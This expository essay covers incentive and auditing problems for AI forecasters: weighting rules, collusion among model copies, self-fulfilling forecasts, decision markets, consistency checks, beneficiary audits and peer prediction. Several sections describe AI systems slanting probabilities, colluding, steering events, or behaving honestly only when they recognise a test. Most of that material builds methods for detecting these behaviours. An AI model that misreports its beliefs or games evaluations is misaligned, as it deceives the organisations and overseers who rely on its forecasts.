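When an organisation gives more weight to forecasters with better records, a forecaster can aim to increase its future weight instead of answering today's question accurately. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that, under the usual weighting rules, a better expected score doesn't always mean a larger expected weight. Such a forecaster can therefore gain by reporting something other than its belief.

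The problem also affects the multiplicative rule, which divides the weights by their sum after each question. Suppose eleven forecasters start with equal weights. Ten report 0%, and the eleventh believes the chance is 50%. If the event happens, the ten lose much of their weight, so the weight the eleventh keeps is a larger share of the total. A good score therefore raises the eleventh's share more if the event happens than if it doesn't, and it maximizes its expected share by reporting about 62%.

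The eleventh forecaster's expected share rises only from 10.41% to 10.46%. When two others report 0%, the best report is 54%, and when only one does, it is 49%, so an organisation with one analyst and one AI has little reason to worry about this incentive. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) found no reason to misreport under standard rules with squared error, but it assumed that forecasters care about their weight before it is divided by the total. Freeman and colleagues object that reputation is relative, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence.

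Their own rule avoids the division:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own Brier score − weighted average Brier score)].

The average is over all forecasters, weighted by their current shares, and η is a step size of at most 0.5. The shares still add up to 1 after each question. Each forecaster's new share is now a linear function of its own score, so a forecaster that maximises its score also maximises its share. If the manager's AI gives the event a 65% chance, the analyst gives it 40% and it happens, the analyst's share falls from 50% to 47% with η = 0.5, much as it did under the multiplicative rule.

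Here too, making honest reporting the best strategy weakens the guarantee on regret. With N forecasters and T questions, regret is guaranteed to be at most 2√(T ln N). For two forecasters and 1,000 questions, that is 53 Brier points in total, versus 1.39 for the multiplicative rule. Actual performance can be much better than the guarantee. On data from a forecasting contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, Freeman and colleagues found that their rule had almost the same regret as a standard rule, though it did worse than the best method for squared error.

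The rule also assumes that forecasters look only one question ahead. A forecaster that plans further ahead might accept a smaller share now to get a larger one later. Freeman and colleagues tested a lottery-based rule for such forecasters in simulations, and its average regret shrank. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses the same problem.

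### Copies that coordinate

Forecasters can sometimes gain by misreporting together even when none could gain by misreporting alone. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If all three report the average, 60%, their total Brier penalty falls by 0.14 whether or not it rains. They can agree in advance to share the gain so that each benefits. Economists call such a guaranteed profit arbitrage, and earlier research showed that every strictly proper scoring rule allows it whenever the forecasters disagree.

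The 0.14 is the sum of the experts' squared distances from their average, so it measures the disagreement that the organisation needs to see. An equal-weight average of the forecasts still gives the right answer, but the organisation can no longer tell that the experts disagreed, give more weight to the one it trusts, or learn from the outcome which of them is best.

Neyman and Roughgarden's remedy makes each expert's reward depend on the others' forecasts. With two experts, each receives its own score minus the other's. Neither can change the part of its reward that depends on the other, so honesty is still best, and the total is always zero, so the two have nothing to gain by colluding. With m experts, the reward is

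own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast,

plus a further term that closes a loophole when some experts report exactly 0% or 100%. The table leaves out that term and any constants.

| Three experts | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Total Brier penalty, honest reports | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Total Brier penalty, all report 60% | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| Total reward under the contract, honest reports | 1.44 | 3.24 |
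| Total reward under the contract, all report 60% | 1.44 | 3.24 |

Under the contract, the group's total depends only on its average forecast. Any change in that average lowers the total under at least one outcome, so the group can't guarantee a profit by changing it.

However, this remedy doesn't suit copies of one AI model, which mostly share the same belief. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that their contract still lets a group raise its expected reward by misreporting together. If three copies all believe the chance of rain is 50% and report it, their total in the table's units is 2.25. If all three report 100%, the total is 0 when it rains and 9 when it doesn't, for an expected total of 4.5. This happens because the contract rewards each copy for the others' errors. Under the ordinary Brier score, copies that share a belief would gain nothing by coordinating. An organisation is better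 off treating all runs of one model as a single forecaster and scoring their average.

Different AI systems might be able to collude without communicating. A developer that enters several systems can submit the average of their forecasts for each one, and models that can predict one another's answers could independently move towards a common number.

### Forecasts that change events

So far the forecast has had no effect on the event. Now suppose the supplier's other customers and its bank can see the forecast of whether it will deliver on time. The higher the forecast, the more orders and credit the supplier gets. Let the true chance of on-time delivery be 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the announced forecast.

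Only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still true after its announcement. Solving p = 0.1 + 0.8p gives p = 50%. But a forecaster that wants the best expected Brier score won't report it. With true chance q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and putting in q = 0.1 + 0.8p gives

expected score = 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)².

Lower is better, so 50% is the worst possible report and 0% and 100% are the best.

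| Announced forecast | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A forecast of 100% is wrong by ten points, but announcing it makes the event much easier to predict, which improves the expected Brier score by more than the error worsens it. A forecast of 0% gets the same expected score, though the supplier will probably deliver in one case and fail in the other. The log score doesn't solve the problem, because the best report is then about 96% or 4%, and at 96% the true chance is 87%.

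The error is smaller when the forecast has a weaker effect on the outcome. If the self-consistent forecast is 70% and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds only 0.2 points to the true chance, the report with the best expected Brier score is about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for every strictly proper rule there are situations where the self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score, even when only one such forecast exists. If the effect of forecasts is drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities, a forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never both self-consistent and best. In simulations with the Brier score, five possible outcomes and 948 random effects, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting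 true probabilities averaged 0.10.

For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that make the error as small as desired, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize mistakes extremely unevenly. In the supplier example, their rule can keep the error within one percentage point only if it penalizes a mistake near 67% almost 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. They also proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this drawback, and that no rule can offer the guarantee for three or more outcomes.

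Training can work better than a new scoring rule. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast, without rewarding it for having influenced them. If the first forecast is 80%, the true chance becomes 74%, so the next forecast is 74%. That moves the true chance to 69%, and the forecasts keep falling until they settle at 50%, where the forecast matches the true chance. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common training methods settle on self-consistent forecasts like this one under suitable conditions.

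Self-consistency isn't always enough to settle which forecast to publish. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Each would be honest, but the bank's customers would care a great deal which one the AI published. An organisation can often avoid this problem by keeping the forecast private, so that it can affect events only through the organisation's own decision.

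### Advice about choices not taken

A company may ask forecasters what would happen under each of several actions and then choose one, which gives them another motive to misreport their beliefs. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of every action, and the market cancels all bets on actions the company doesn't take.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can gain by misreporting to a company that is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%. The expert, who trades last, believes solar's chance is 33% and agrees about wind. The market pays for improving on the previous forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't change that forecast. If the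 expert instead reports 33% for solar and 0% for wind, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9. Nobody learns that the wind forecast was false, because the company never builds wind power.

A single adviser who is scored only on accuracy has a similar motive to steer the company towards predictable actions. Suppose action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. If the adviser reports these chances honestly, the company chooses A and the adviser expects a log score of −0.69. If the adviser claims that A has only a 20% chance, the company chooses B and the adviser expects −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

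The standard solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company follows the forecasts 95% of the time and takes the other action 5% of the time. It multiplies the expert's payment by 20 when it takes the unlikely action, and divides the payment by 0.95 when it takes the likely one. On average, each action's forecast then counts in full, whichever action the company favours. In the energy example, the expert earns 2/9 by being honest, while lying about wind loses 0.32 on the wind forecast and brings the total to −0.10.

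Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty requires every action to have a nonzero chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the best-looking action can still have a very high chance. But the company must be willing to take the worse action when the draw selects it. In the energy example, a 5% chance of choosing solar lowers the overall chance of profit by only a third of a percentage point. Few hospitals would accept even a 1% chance of choosing a treatment that they expected to kill the patient. A 1% chance also means multiplying some payments by 100, so the expert's earnings depend heavily on rare draws.

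A company can avoid the draw in several ways. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of a proxy for the result, one the company can observe whichever action it chooses. The company can also ask one expert only for a recommendation and reward the expert according to how well the chosen action turns out. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a company that maximises expected value. However, the company must put a value on every outcome, and it doesn't get honest probabilities for each action.

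A third approach, from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), uses two forecasters and gives each its own score minus the other's, as in Neyman and Roughgarden's contract for two experts. The company acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. Suppose one AI claims that A has a 20% chance while the other honestly says 50%. The company still chooses A, and the AI that lied expects to finish 0.09 Brier points behind. If both lie, either one can gain by switching to the truth. Steering the company towards a predictable action doesn't help either AI, because it would improve both scores equally.

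Hudson proves this for forecasters who all know the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for AI systems that run different searches and find different evidence.

Conditional forecasts can mislead even when everyone is honest. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* discusses markets on whether a company would do better with or without its chief executive. If the board has private information and will act on it, the traders' forecasts reflect both the effects of each decision and what the decision would reveal about that information. The remedy is to share the board's information with the forecasters, or let people who have it trade, and to announce clearly when the decision is about to be made. An organisation that asks an AI about a launch should likewise tell the AI what it already knows, and ask what the launch would cause, not what would probably be true if it chose to launch.

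### Where an AI's motive could come from

A person may misreport a belief to win a prize, but an AI's motive for misreporting is less obvious. Astral Codex Ten counts this as an advantage over prediction markets, since "AIs aren't after your money". That is a reasonable starting assumption for a model trained with a proper score on questions that had already resolved. The model couldn't have influenced those outcomes, so the training rewarded only accuracy.

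Hudson describes how a model could still come to steer events. It might learn to compare possible forecasts by the score each would bring, counting the effect of announcing the forecast. A developer might keep whichever of many models scored best after release, and so select one whose forecasts happened to fulfil themselves. A model trained only on past events might also behave differently once it is in use and has information showing that people act on its answers. In Hudson's toy experiments, models learned to manipulate outcomes when the set-up rewarded it. Training them on the difference between two forecasters' scores removed the behaviour faster and more completely than just taking away the reward for it.

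The developer's interests are a more ordinary source of slanted forecasts. Bot makers' choices produced the spiked distributions, and a developer whose sales depend on a leaderboard has the same reason to exaggerate as any other contestant. Some developers also trade. One start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A company that sold forecasts while holding bets on the same events could profit by changing its clients' opinions, although nothing suggests that this start-up did so. Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the world's most powerful companies control such systems, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

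Finally, a model might have something like aims of its own. For example, it might understate a project's chance of success because it objects to the project.

The models in Hudson's experiments were far simpler than the ones that forecast real events. Neither those experiments nor the results from ForecastBench and FutureEval show a language model reporting a probability it didn't believe to gain something. There is good theoretical support for the possibility that AI forecasting systems misreport strategically, but it hasn't been established that they do. Strategic misreporting is also hard to define, because the idea assumes that a model has beliefs that its reports can differ from.

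ForecastBench and FutureEval measure average accuracy, which an AI would hardly affect by slanting a few selected forecasts, so it isn't very reassuring that their results show no case of this. If an AI moved one forecast in 50 by ten percentage points and was honest about the rest, its mean Brier score would worsen by only 0.0002. Even with the AI's honest forecasts for comparison, an organisation would need more than 30,000 resolved questions to detect the difference from scores alone.

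## Tests that can expose a slanted forecaster

Average scores are a slow way to find out whether a forecaster slants some of its answers. Two kinds of test check for slant more directly, and the people who run them don't need to be able to make the forecasts themselves. Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions obey the laws of probability. They don't require outcomes, so an organisation can run them on questions that won't resolve for ten years. Audits are done after the outcomes are known, and test whether the forecaster's errors favour someone.

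### How inconsistent forecasts allow a sure gain

Suppose the AI gives on-time delivery a 60% chance and, when asked separately, gives a missed deadline a 50% chance. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, and at least one forecast is wrong. Based on its forecasts, the AI should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the delivery is on time, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. A bettor who sells the AI both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, gaining 10 cents whatever happens. If the forecasts added up to 90%, the bettor could gain 10 cents by buying both tickets from the AI instead.

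Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, build on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a bettor can find a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits all of the forecasts. The person running the check therefore needs to do arithmetic but doesn't need a view about the supplier. However, the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

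| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its negation add up to 100% | 60% and 50% |
| Conjunction | "A and B" can't be likelier than A or B alone, or less likely than A + B − 100% | Rain in one city 70%, in another 60%, in both 65% |
| Conditional probability | Chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B if A happens | Ship leaves on time 60%; delivery on time if it does 50%; both 40% |
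| Expected future forecasts | Today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts that might replace it, weighted by their chances | 40% today, with an even chance of moving to 70% or 30% after Friday's inspection |

In the rain example, the chance that it rains in both cities must be between 30% and 60%. ForecastBench's data already include combination questions of this kind, as Peng and colleagues describe.

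The sure gain is harder to see in the shipping example, where the chance of both events should be 30%. The bettor sells the AI a $1 ticket on both events for 40 cents and spends 30 cents on half a ticket on the ship leaving on time. The bettor also agrees to pay the AI 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the delivery is on time, but this second bet is called off if the ship leaves late. In that case, the bettor keeps 10 cents. If the ship leaves on time, the half-ticket pays 50 cents, which covers the second bet. An on-time delivery then earns the bettor $1 from that bet, which covers the $1 owed to the AI, and a late delivery means neither ticket pays, so the bettor still keeps 10 cents.

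### What the checks have found

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed the method for systems that are better than any available judge. Their clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Even a beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns can't change who is winning. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of the original and rotated boards usually stayed within 0.05 of each other, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, but they differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of positions. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many.

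They also tested GPT-4 on forecasting questions, including two wordings of the one about Cavendish bananas. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%, when they should have totaled 100%. They counted 58.8% of its answers as strong violations of Bayes' rule, a check on conditional probabilities. But the threshold was stricter there, because two products that should have been equal only had to differ by four points to count as a strong violation.

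Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models. They measured inconsistency by the sure gain of a trader who is paid by the log score rather than at a fixed price per ticket. The log score makes errors near 0% and 100% count for more. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite add up to 110% and give a gain of 0.01, their threshold for failing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but the gain is almost six times as large.

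| Check | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected future forecasts | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive number means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The figures for single checks are rough because there were few forecasters, and which of the ten checks comes top is partly due to chance. More capable models also tend to do better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks. So consistency is some evidence of accuracy, but an organisation may learn little from it about a model it already knows is capable.

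Newer models tested in 2026 varied widely in consistency. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 linked questions about a stock's return on the next trading day. The sure gain per dollar staked averaged 0.2 cents for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. (On this scale, the 60% and 50% pair gives 5 cents.) The models' consistency and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91, although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

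Irrelevant remarks, even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. One of the largest effects came when a user with no expertise gave a gut feeling of about 70%. This suggests that the negation check could help detect flattery. If the user's opinion of 70% raises the forecasts for both an event and its negation, they will sum to more than 100%.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log, and compared their direct answers with the answers implied by their other probabilities. The two differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by the equivalent of about nine points near 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Within every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable,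 because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

Real forecasting questions are harder. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions and their negations. The mean squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 100% was 0.047, so the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points. GPT-5.1 is a year old, but its age probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Potash's models had all the evidence in the prompt, while a system that searches separately for each question may find different articles. Averaging ten runs removed about half of the inconsistency.

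This noise makes a small slant hard to detect. If an AI exaggerates an event's chance by five points in one wording and answers honestly in the other, the sums will be five points too high on average. With a typical gap of 22 points, detecting that excess takes about 150 pairs.

### Watching how forecasts change

An organisation can also check a forecaster's revisions against the rule that today's forecast should equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a simple test from this rule. The test squares every change in the forecast, from the first forecast to the final outcome of 0 or 1, and adds up the squares. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the total averages p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

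Their example is the chance that two coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0 and the total is 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then moves to 0 or 100%, for a total of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The general result follows from one line of algebra. When a forecast moves from a to b,

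(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b).

If b equals a on average, the right side averages zero, so at every step the average squared movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Once the outcome is known, none of the initial uncertainty p(1 − p) remains.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and the forecasts moved 20% too much. An AI that fails by a similar amount is no worse than many people. A variant they mention in passing is more useful for detecting slant, because it tests whether forecasts keep returning to a particular value. If a client wants the forecast of a merger's chance to stay at 80%, the auditor can subtract 80% from each forecast and multiply the result by the forecast's next fall, counting a rise as a negative fall. For an honest forecaster, this product averages zero. A positive average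 means that the forecasts return toward 80% more than the evidence warrants.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes in a model's belief as it reasons step by step within a single answer. They used another model to read a probability off each step. On forecasting questions, a belief that started ten points higher typically moved about 0.4 points further up at the next step, so the models tended to reinforce their first guess. Independent random errors in reading the first belief would push the result the other way, so they can't explain it. All the models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. This kind of stubbornness doesn't favour any side, but it would make a slanted first guess harder to correct.

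### Why a consistent forecaster can still be wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check and the check on expected future forecasts. More generally, any set of forecasts that fits some probability distribution will pass, however badly that distribution describes the world. Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably correct them. Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

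Yuan and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts made them fully consistent but worsened the score by 4.0%. Training a small model to read the reasoning behind the linked forecasts improved the score by 9.3%, and most of that gain disappeared when the researchers withheld the reasoning.

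A slanted forecast can still pass consistency checks. Suppose the AI believes that a supplier has an 80% chance of receiving a key part by Friday. With the part, the chance of on-time delivery is 80%, and without it 5%, which makes 65% overall. To report 50% instead, the AI can lower the chance of on-time delivery with the part from 80% to 61%, and its forecasts will still pass every check. It could instead lower the chance that the part arrives, but that forecast resolves on Friday, so a series of such errors would soon show up. Consistency checks therefore limit which forecasts an AI can slant without being detected, and they work best alongside outcomes on the linked questions that resolve early.

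The AI can give consistent answers without planning to if its slant affects its whole view of the supplier, because its separate answers will then agree. If the slant depends on a question's wording, the AI can still hide it by recognising that two questions are linked. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly consistent. An auditor should therefore ask linked questions in separate sessions, mixed with other questions, and make sure the system has no memory of earlier sessions.

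Developers may also train models to pass these checks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes Dutch books as a training objective. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. In their experiments, adjusting a model's forecasts to pass one check didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. They suggest using an adversary that keeps generating new checks.

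### Auditing forecasts by who benefits

Outcomes can expose even a perfectly consistent slant. The auditor first labels each question by who would gain from a high forecast and who would gain from a low one. For an AI developer's system, one group might cover the developer's own products, and another might cover laws that would restrict the developer. Once the questions resolve, the auditor averages the forecast minus the outcome within each group. For a calibrated forecaster, this average should be near zero in every group.

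For an event with a 30% chance, the outcome has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average slant of s at the usual 5% significance level, the audit needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.458 ÷ s)²

resolved questions. For a five-point slant, s is 0.05 and n is about 660.

| Average slant on events near 30% | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 165 |
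| 5 points | about 660 |
| 2 points | about 4,100 |
| 1 point | about 16,500 |

Checking for a worse Brier score would be much less efficient. A five-point slant worsens the expected score by only 0.0025, and an auditor would need about 2,600 questions to detect that, even if they had the honest forecasts for comparison.

A forecaster can fail the audit without favouring anyone. For example, the general lean towards Yes that Spiro found in older models would look like a slant in favour of whoever wanted a Yes. Comparing questions where the AI's developer gains from a high forecast with questions where it gains from a low one solves this, because any general lean towards Yes cancels out. If the AI adds five points in the first group and subtracts five in the second, the groups' average errors differ by ten points. About 330 questions in each group are enough to detect that, so the total is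 still 660. If the AI slants its forecasts in only one group, the audit needs about 1,300 questions in each.

The auditor has to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes. Someone who tries 20 unrelated groupings has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" slant in an honest forecaster. Correcting for 20 attempts raises the number of questions needed from 660 to about 1,250. Questions about the same war or company also tend to have correlated outcomes, so 660 of them provide less evidence than 660 independent ones.

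A test can easily miss a rare slant. If the AI moves one forecast in 50 by ten points, the average over all questions changes by 0.2 points, and detecting that would take over 400,000 questions. An auditor who can guess which questions the AI slants can test those separately and needs only about 165. But an organisation that resolves 500 questions a year would collect ten of these a year, so the audit would take more than 16 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. With one year's ten questions, the auditor could detect only a slant of roughly 40 points or more.

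Some slants also prevent an audit from getting the evidence that would expose them. If the AI understates a project's chance of success and the company cancels the project, the question never resolves. The audit then covers only projects that went ahead, where the AI's forecasts were not low enough to cause a cancellation. The company could test low forecasts by approving a few of those projects at random, but that is expensive for the same reason that random choices are expensive in decision markets.

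### Comparing independently built models

Evaluators can compare an AI's forecasts with those of a second AI instead of with outcomes. Outcomes are noisy because they are always 0 or 1, while two good forecasters may typically differ by only 14 percentage points. If the two systems would otherwise agree on average, detecting a five-point slant in one of them takes about 63 questions instead of 660, and none of the questions has to resolve.

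Two systems may differ for innocent reasons, so the auditor should again compare groups of questions. Suppose system A's forecasts average two points above system B's on ordinary questions, but seven points above on questions where A's developer gains from a high forecast. The extra five points need explaining. There may be a good explanation, such as A having more information about its own developer, but the auditor can only check that against outcomes.

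The comparison can't detect a slant that both systems share. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and one model's answers can end up in another's training data. If every available system has been trained to sound optimistic about technology, their agreement isn't evidence that the optimism is justified. An organisation should include a system with different training, or human forecasts made without AI, even if these are less accurate. Avoiding the shared slant matters more than precision here, because random errors average out over many questions.

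### Questions that only the auditor can answer

An auditor can test the AI on past events if it knows their outcomes and those outcomes were never published, so it doesn't have to wait for new events. For example, a company with records of 660 completed deliveries can give the AI the information available before each one and ask whether it arrived on time. The AI can't find the answers by searching the web, and the audit can finish in a day. The auditor can also choose events on which the AI would have a reason to slant its forecast, and change who benefits while keeping the facts the same, just as the paired-prompt test changes the asker's opinion.

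Invented cases can reveal more, because their author knows the true probability as well as the outcome. Potash generated records from fixed probabilities and replaced real names with made-up ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Comparing forecasts with the true probabilities removes the noise of single outcomes. If an AI's answers usually miss the true probability by ten points in either direction, about 31 cases are enough to reveal a five-point slant. But an AI that slants forecasts about its developer may not slant forecasts about an invented company, because an invented company can't reward anyone.

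### Whether the AI can recognise a test

An AI that is honest only when it recognises a test would pass most of these checks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in almost every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring, but the finding doesn't prove that the model can tell tests from real work, because a model that always suspected a test would produce the same result. Forecasting tests may also be harder to recognise than elaborate invented scenarios, since a test question about a delivery can look exactly like a real one.

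An organisation can measure whether a model can tell tests from real use by giving it equal numbers of real and test prompts and asking it to sort them. About 200 prompts are enough to detect a model that sorts 60% of them correctly. The model might hide its ability, so it's worth giving the same task to a different model, which may notice the same clues. Typical clues are an old date, restricted search, or a question with no apparent purpose.

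Tests built from real work are safer. The organisation can take a question the manager asked in the morning and send its negation that afternoon in the same format. An audit of resolved forecasts is safer still, because the AI made them all for actual use, although it might behave better if it knows that audits take place.

| Fault | Test | Data needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that change with the wording or contradict one another | Consistency checks | Linked questions in separate sessions; no outcomes | Errors and slants that are consistent |
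| Forecasts that keep returning to a convenient value | Test of revisions | Repeated forecasts on the same questions | A constant slant that lasts until the outcome |
| Forecasts moved towards the asker's opinion | Paired prompts | The same question with different opinions | Slants unrelated to the asker |
| A steady slant in someone's favour | Audit by beneficiary | About 660 resolved questions for five points near 30% | Rare slants and cancelled projects |
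| A slant peculiar to one developer's system | Comparison with independently built models | About 60 shared questions for five points; no outcomes | Slants that all the models share |
| A slant on questions that resolve too late to audit | Questions only the auditor can answer | Unpublished outcomes or invented cases | An AI that recognises the test or has nothing to gain |
| Good behaviour only in tests | Sorting real prompts from test prompts | About 200 mixed prompts | A model that hides what it can recognise |

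## Scoring forecasts when the outcome is far off or never known

An organisation may want to rate or pay its forecasters long before a question resolves, and some questions, such as how an unlaunched product would have sold, never resolve. Economists have worked out several ways to score forecasts in these cases by comparing them with other forecasts. How well these methods suit a strong AI depends on how they score a forecaster who knows more than the others.

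### Peer prediction

The obvious method is to reward people for agreeing with each other, but that discourages them from reporting anything unusual. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show this with buyers rating a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product are satisfied 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A dissatisfied buyer should suspect that the product is bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. A dissatisfied buyer who is rewarded for matching the next rating therefore does best to falsely report being satisfied.

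Peer prediction turns each rating into a probability forecast of someone else's rating and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. For example, a buyer's rating of "dissatisfied" becomes a forecast that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, and a rating of "satisfied" becomes a forecast of 71%. A dissatisfied buyer believes the chance is 54%, so an honest rating has a higher expected log score (−0.69) than a false one (−0.76). The organiser does the arithmetic, so the buyer only has to give a rating. In forecasting, the rating could be a forecaster's report of whether their research found evidence for or against the event.

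Honesty is a buyer's best choice only if the other buyers are honest too. If every buyer says "satisfied" whatever happened, each gets a log score of −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 that honest buyers average. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could gain by colluding.

A forecaster who knows more than its peers has a different reason to lie, because peer prediction rewards information only if it helps to predict what someone else will report. Suppose one rater is an AI that has read the engineering files and knows the product will break in its third year. Buyers rate the product in the first month, when it seems good, so 85% of them will be satisfied. The AI expects a score of −0.65 if it warns of the defect by answering "dissatisfied", and −0.48 if it answers "satisfied".

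Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report private information separately, so the organiser can calculate better forecasts of the next rating. This can remove the AI's reason to lie, but doesn't give it a reason to mention the defect, because the defect has no effect on the next rating.

### The Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

Peer prediction also requires the organiser to know figures like the 85% and 45%, which is unrealistic for a one-off event. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking everyone two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? Lehmann (2024), a review of such methods, lists long-term forecasting among the possible uses. An answer's score is

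ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted),

and each person also gets a score for the accuracy of their prediction.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the idea with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. In the paper's model, 60% of people say yes, but 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People know these two percentages but not which one applies. If both cases seem equally likely at first, someone who answers yes will predict that 78% of people say yes, and someone who answers no will predict 66%.

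| Answer | Share who give it | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
| No | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |

Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted, instead of the majority's. They tested this on 490 two-choice questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, none of which was about the future. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with a reduction of 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. It was useful for art because experts all know that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again with each voter. An art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the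 time.

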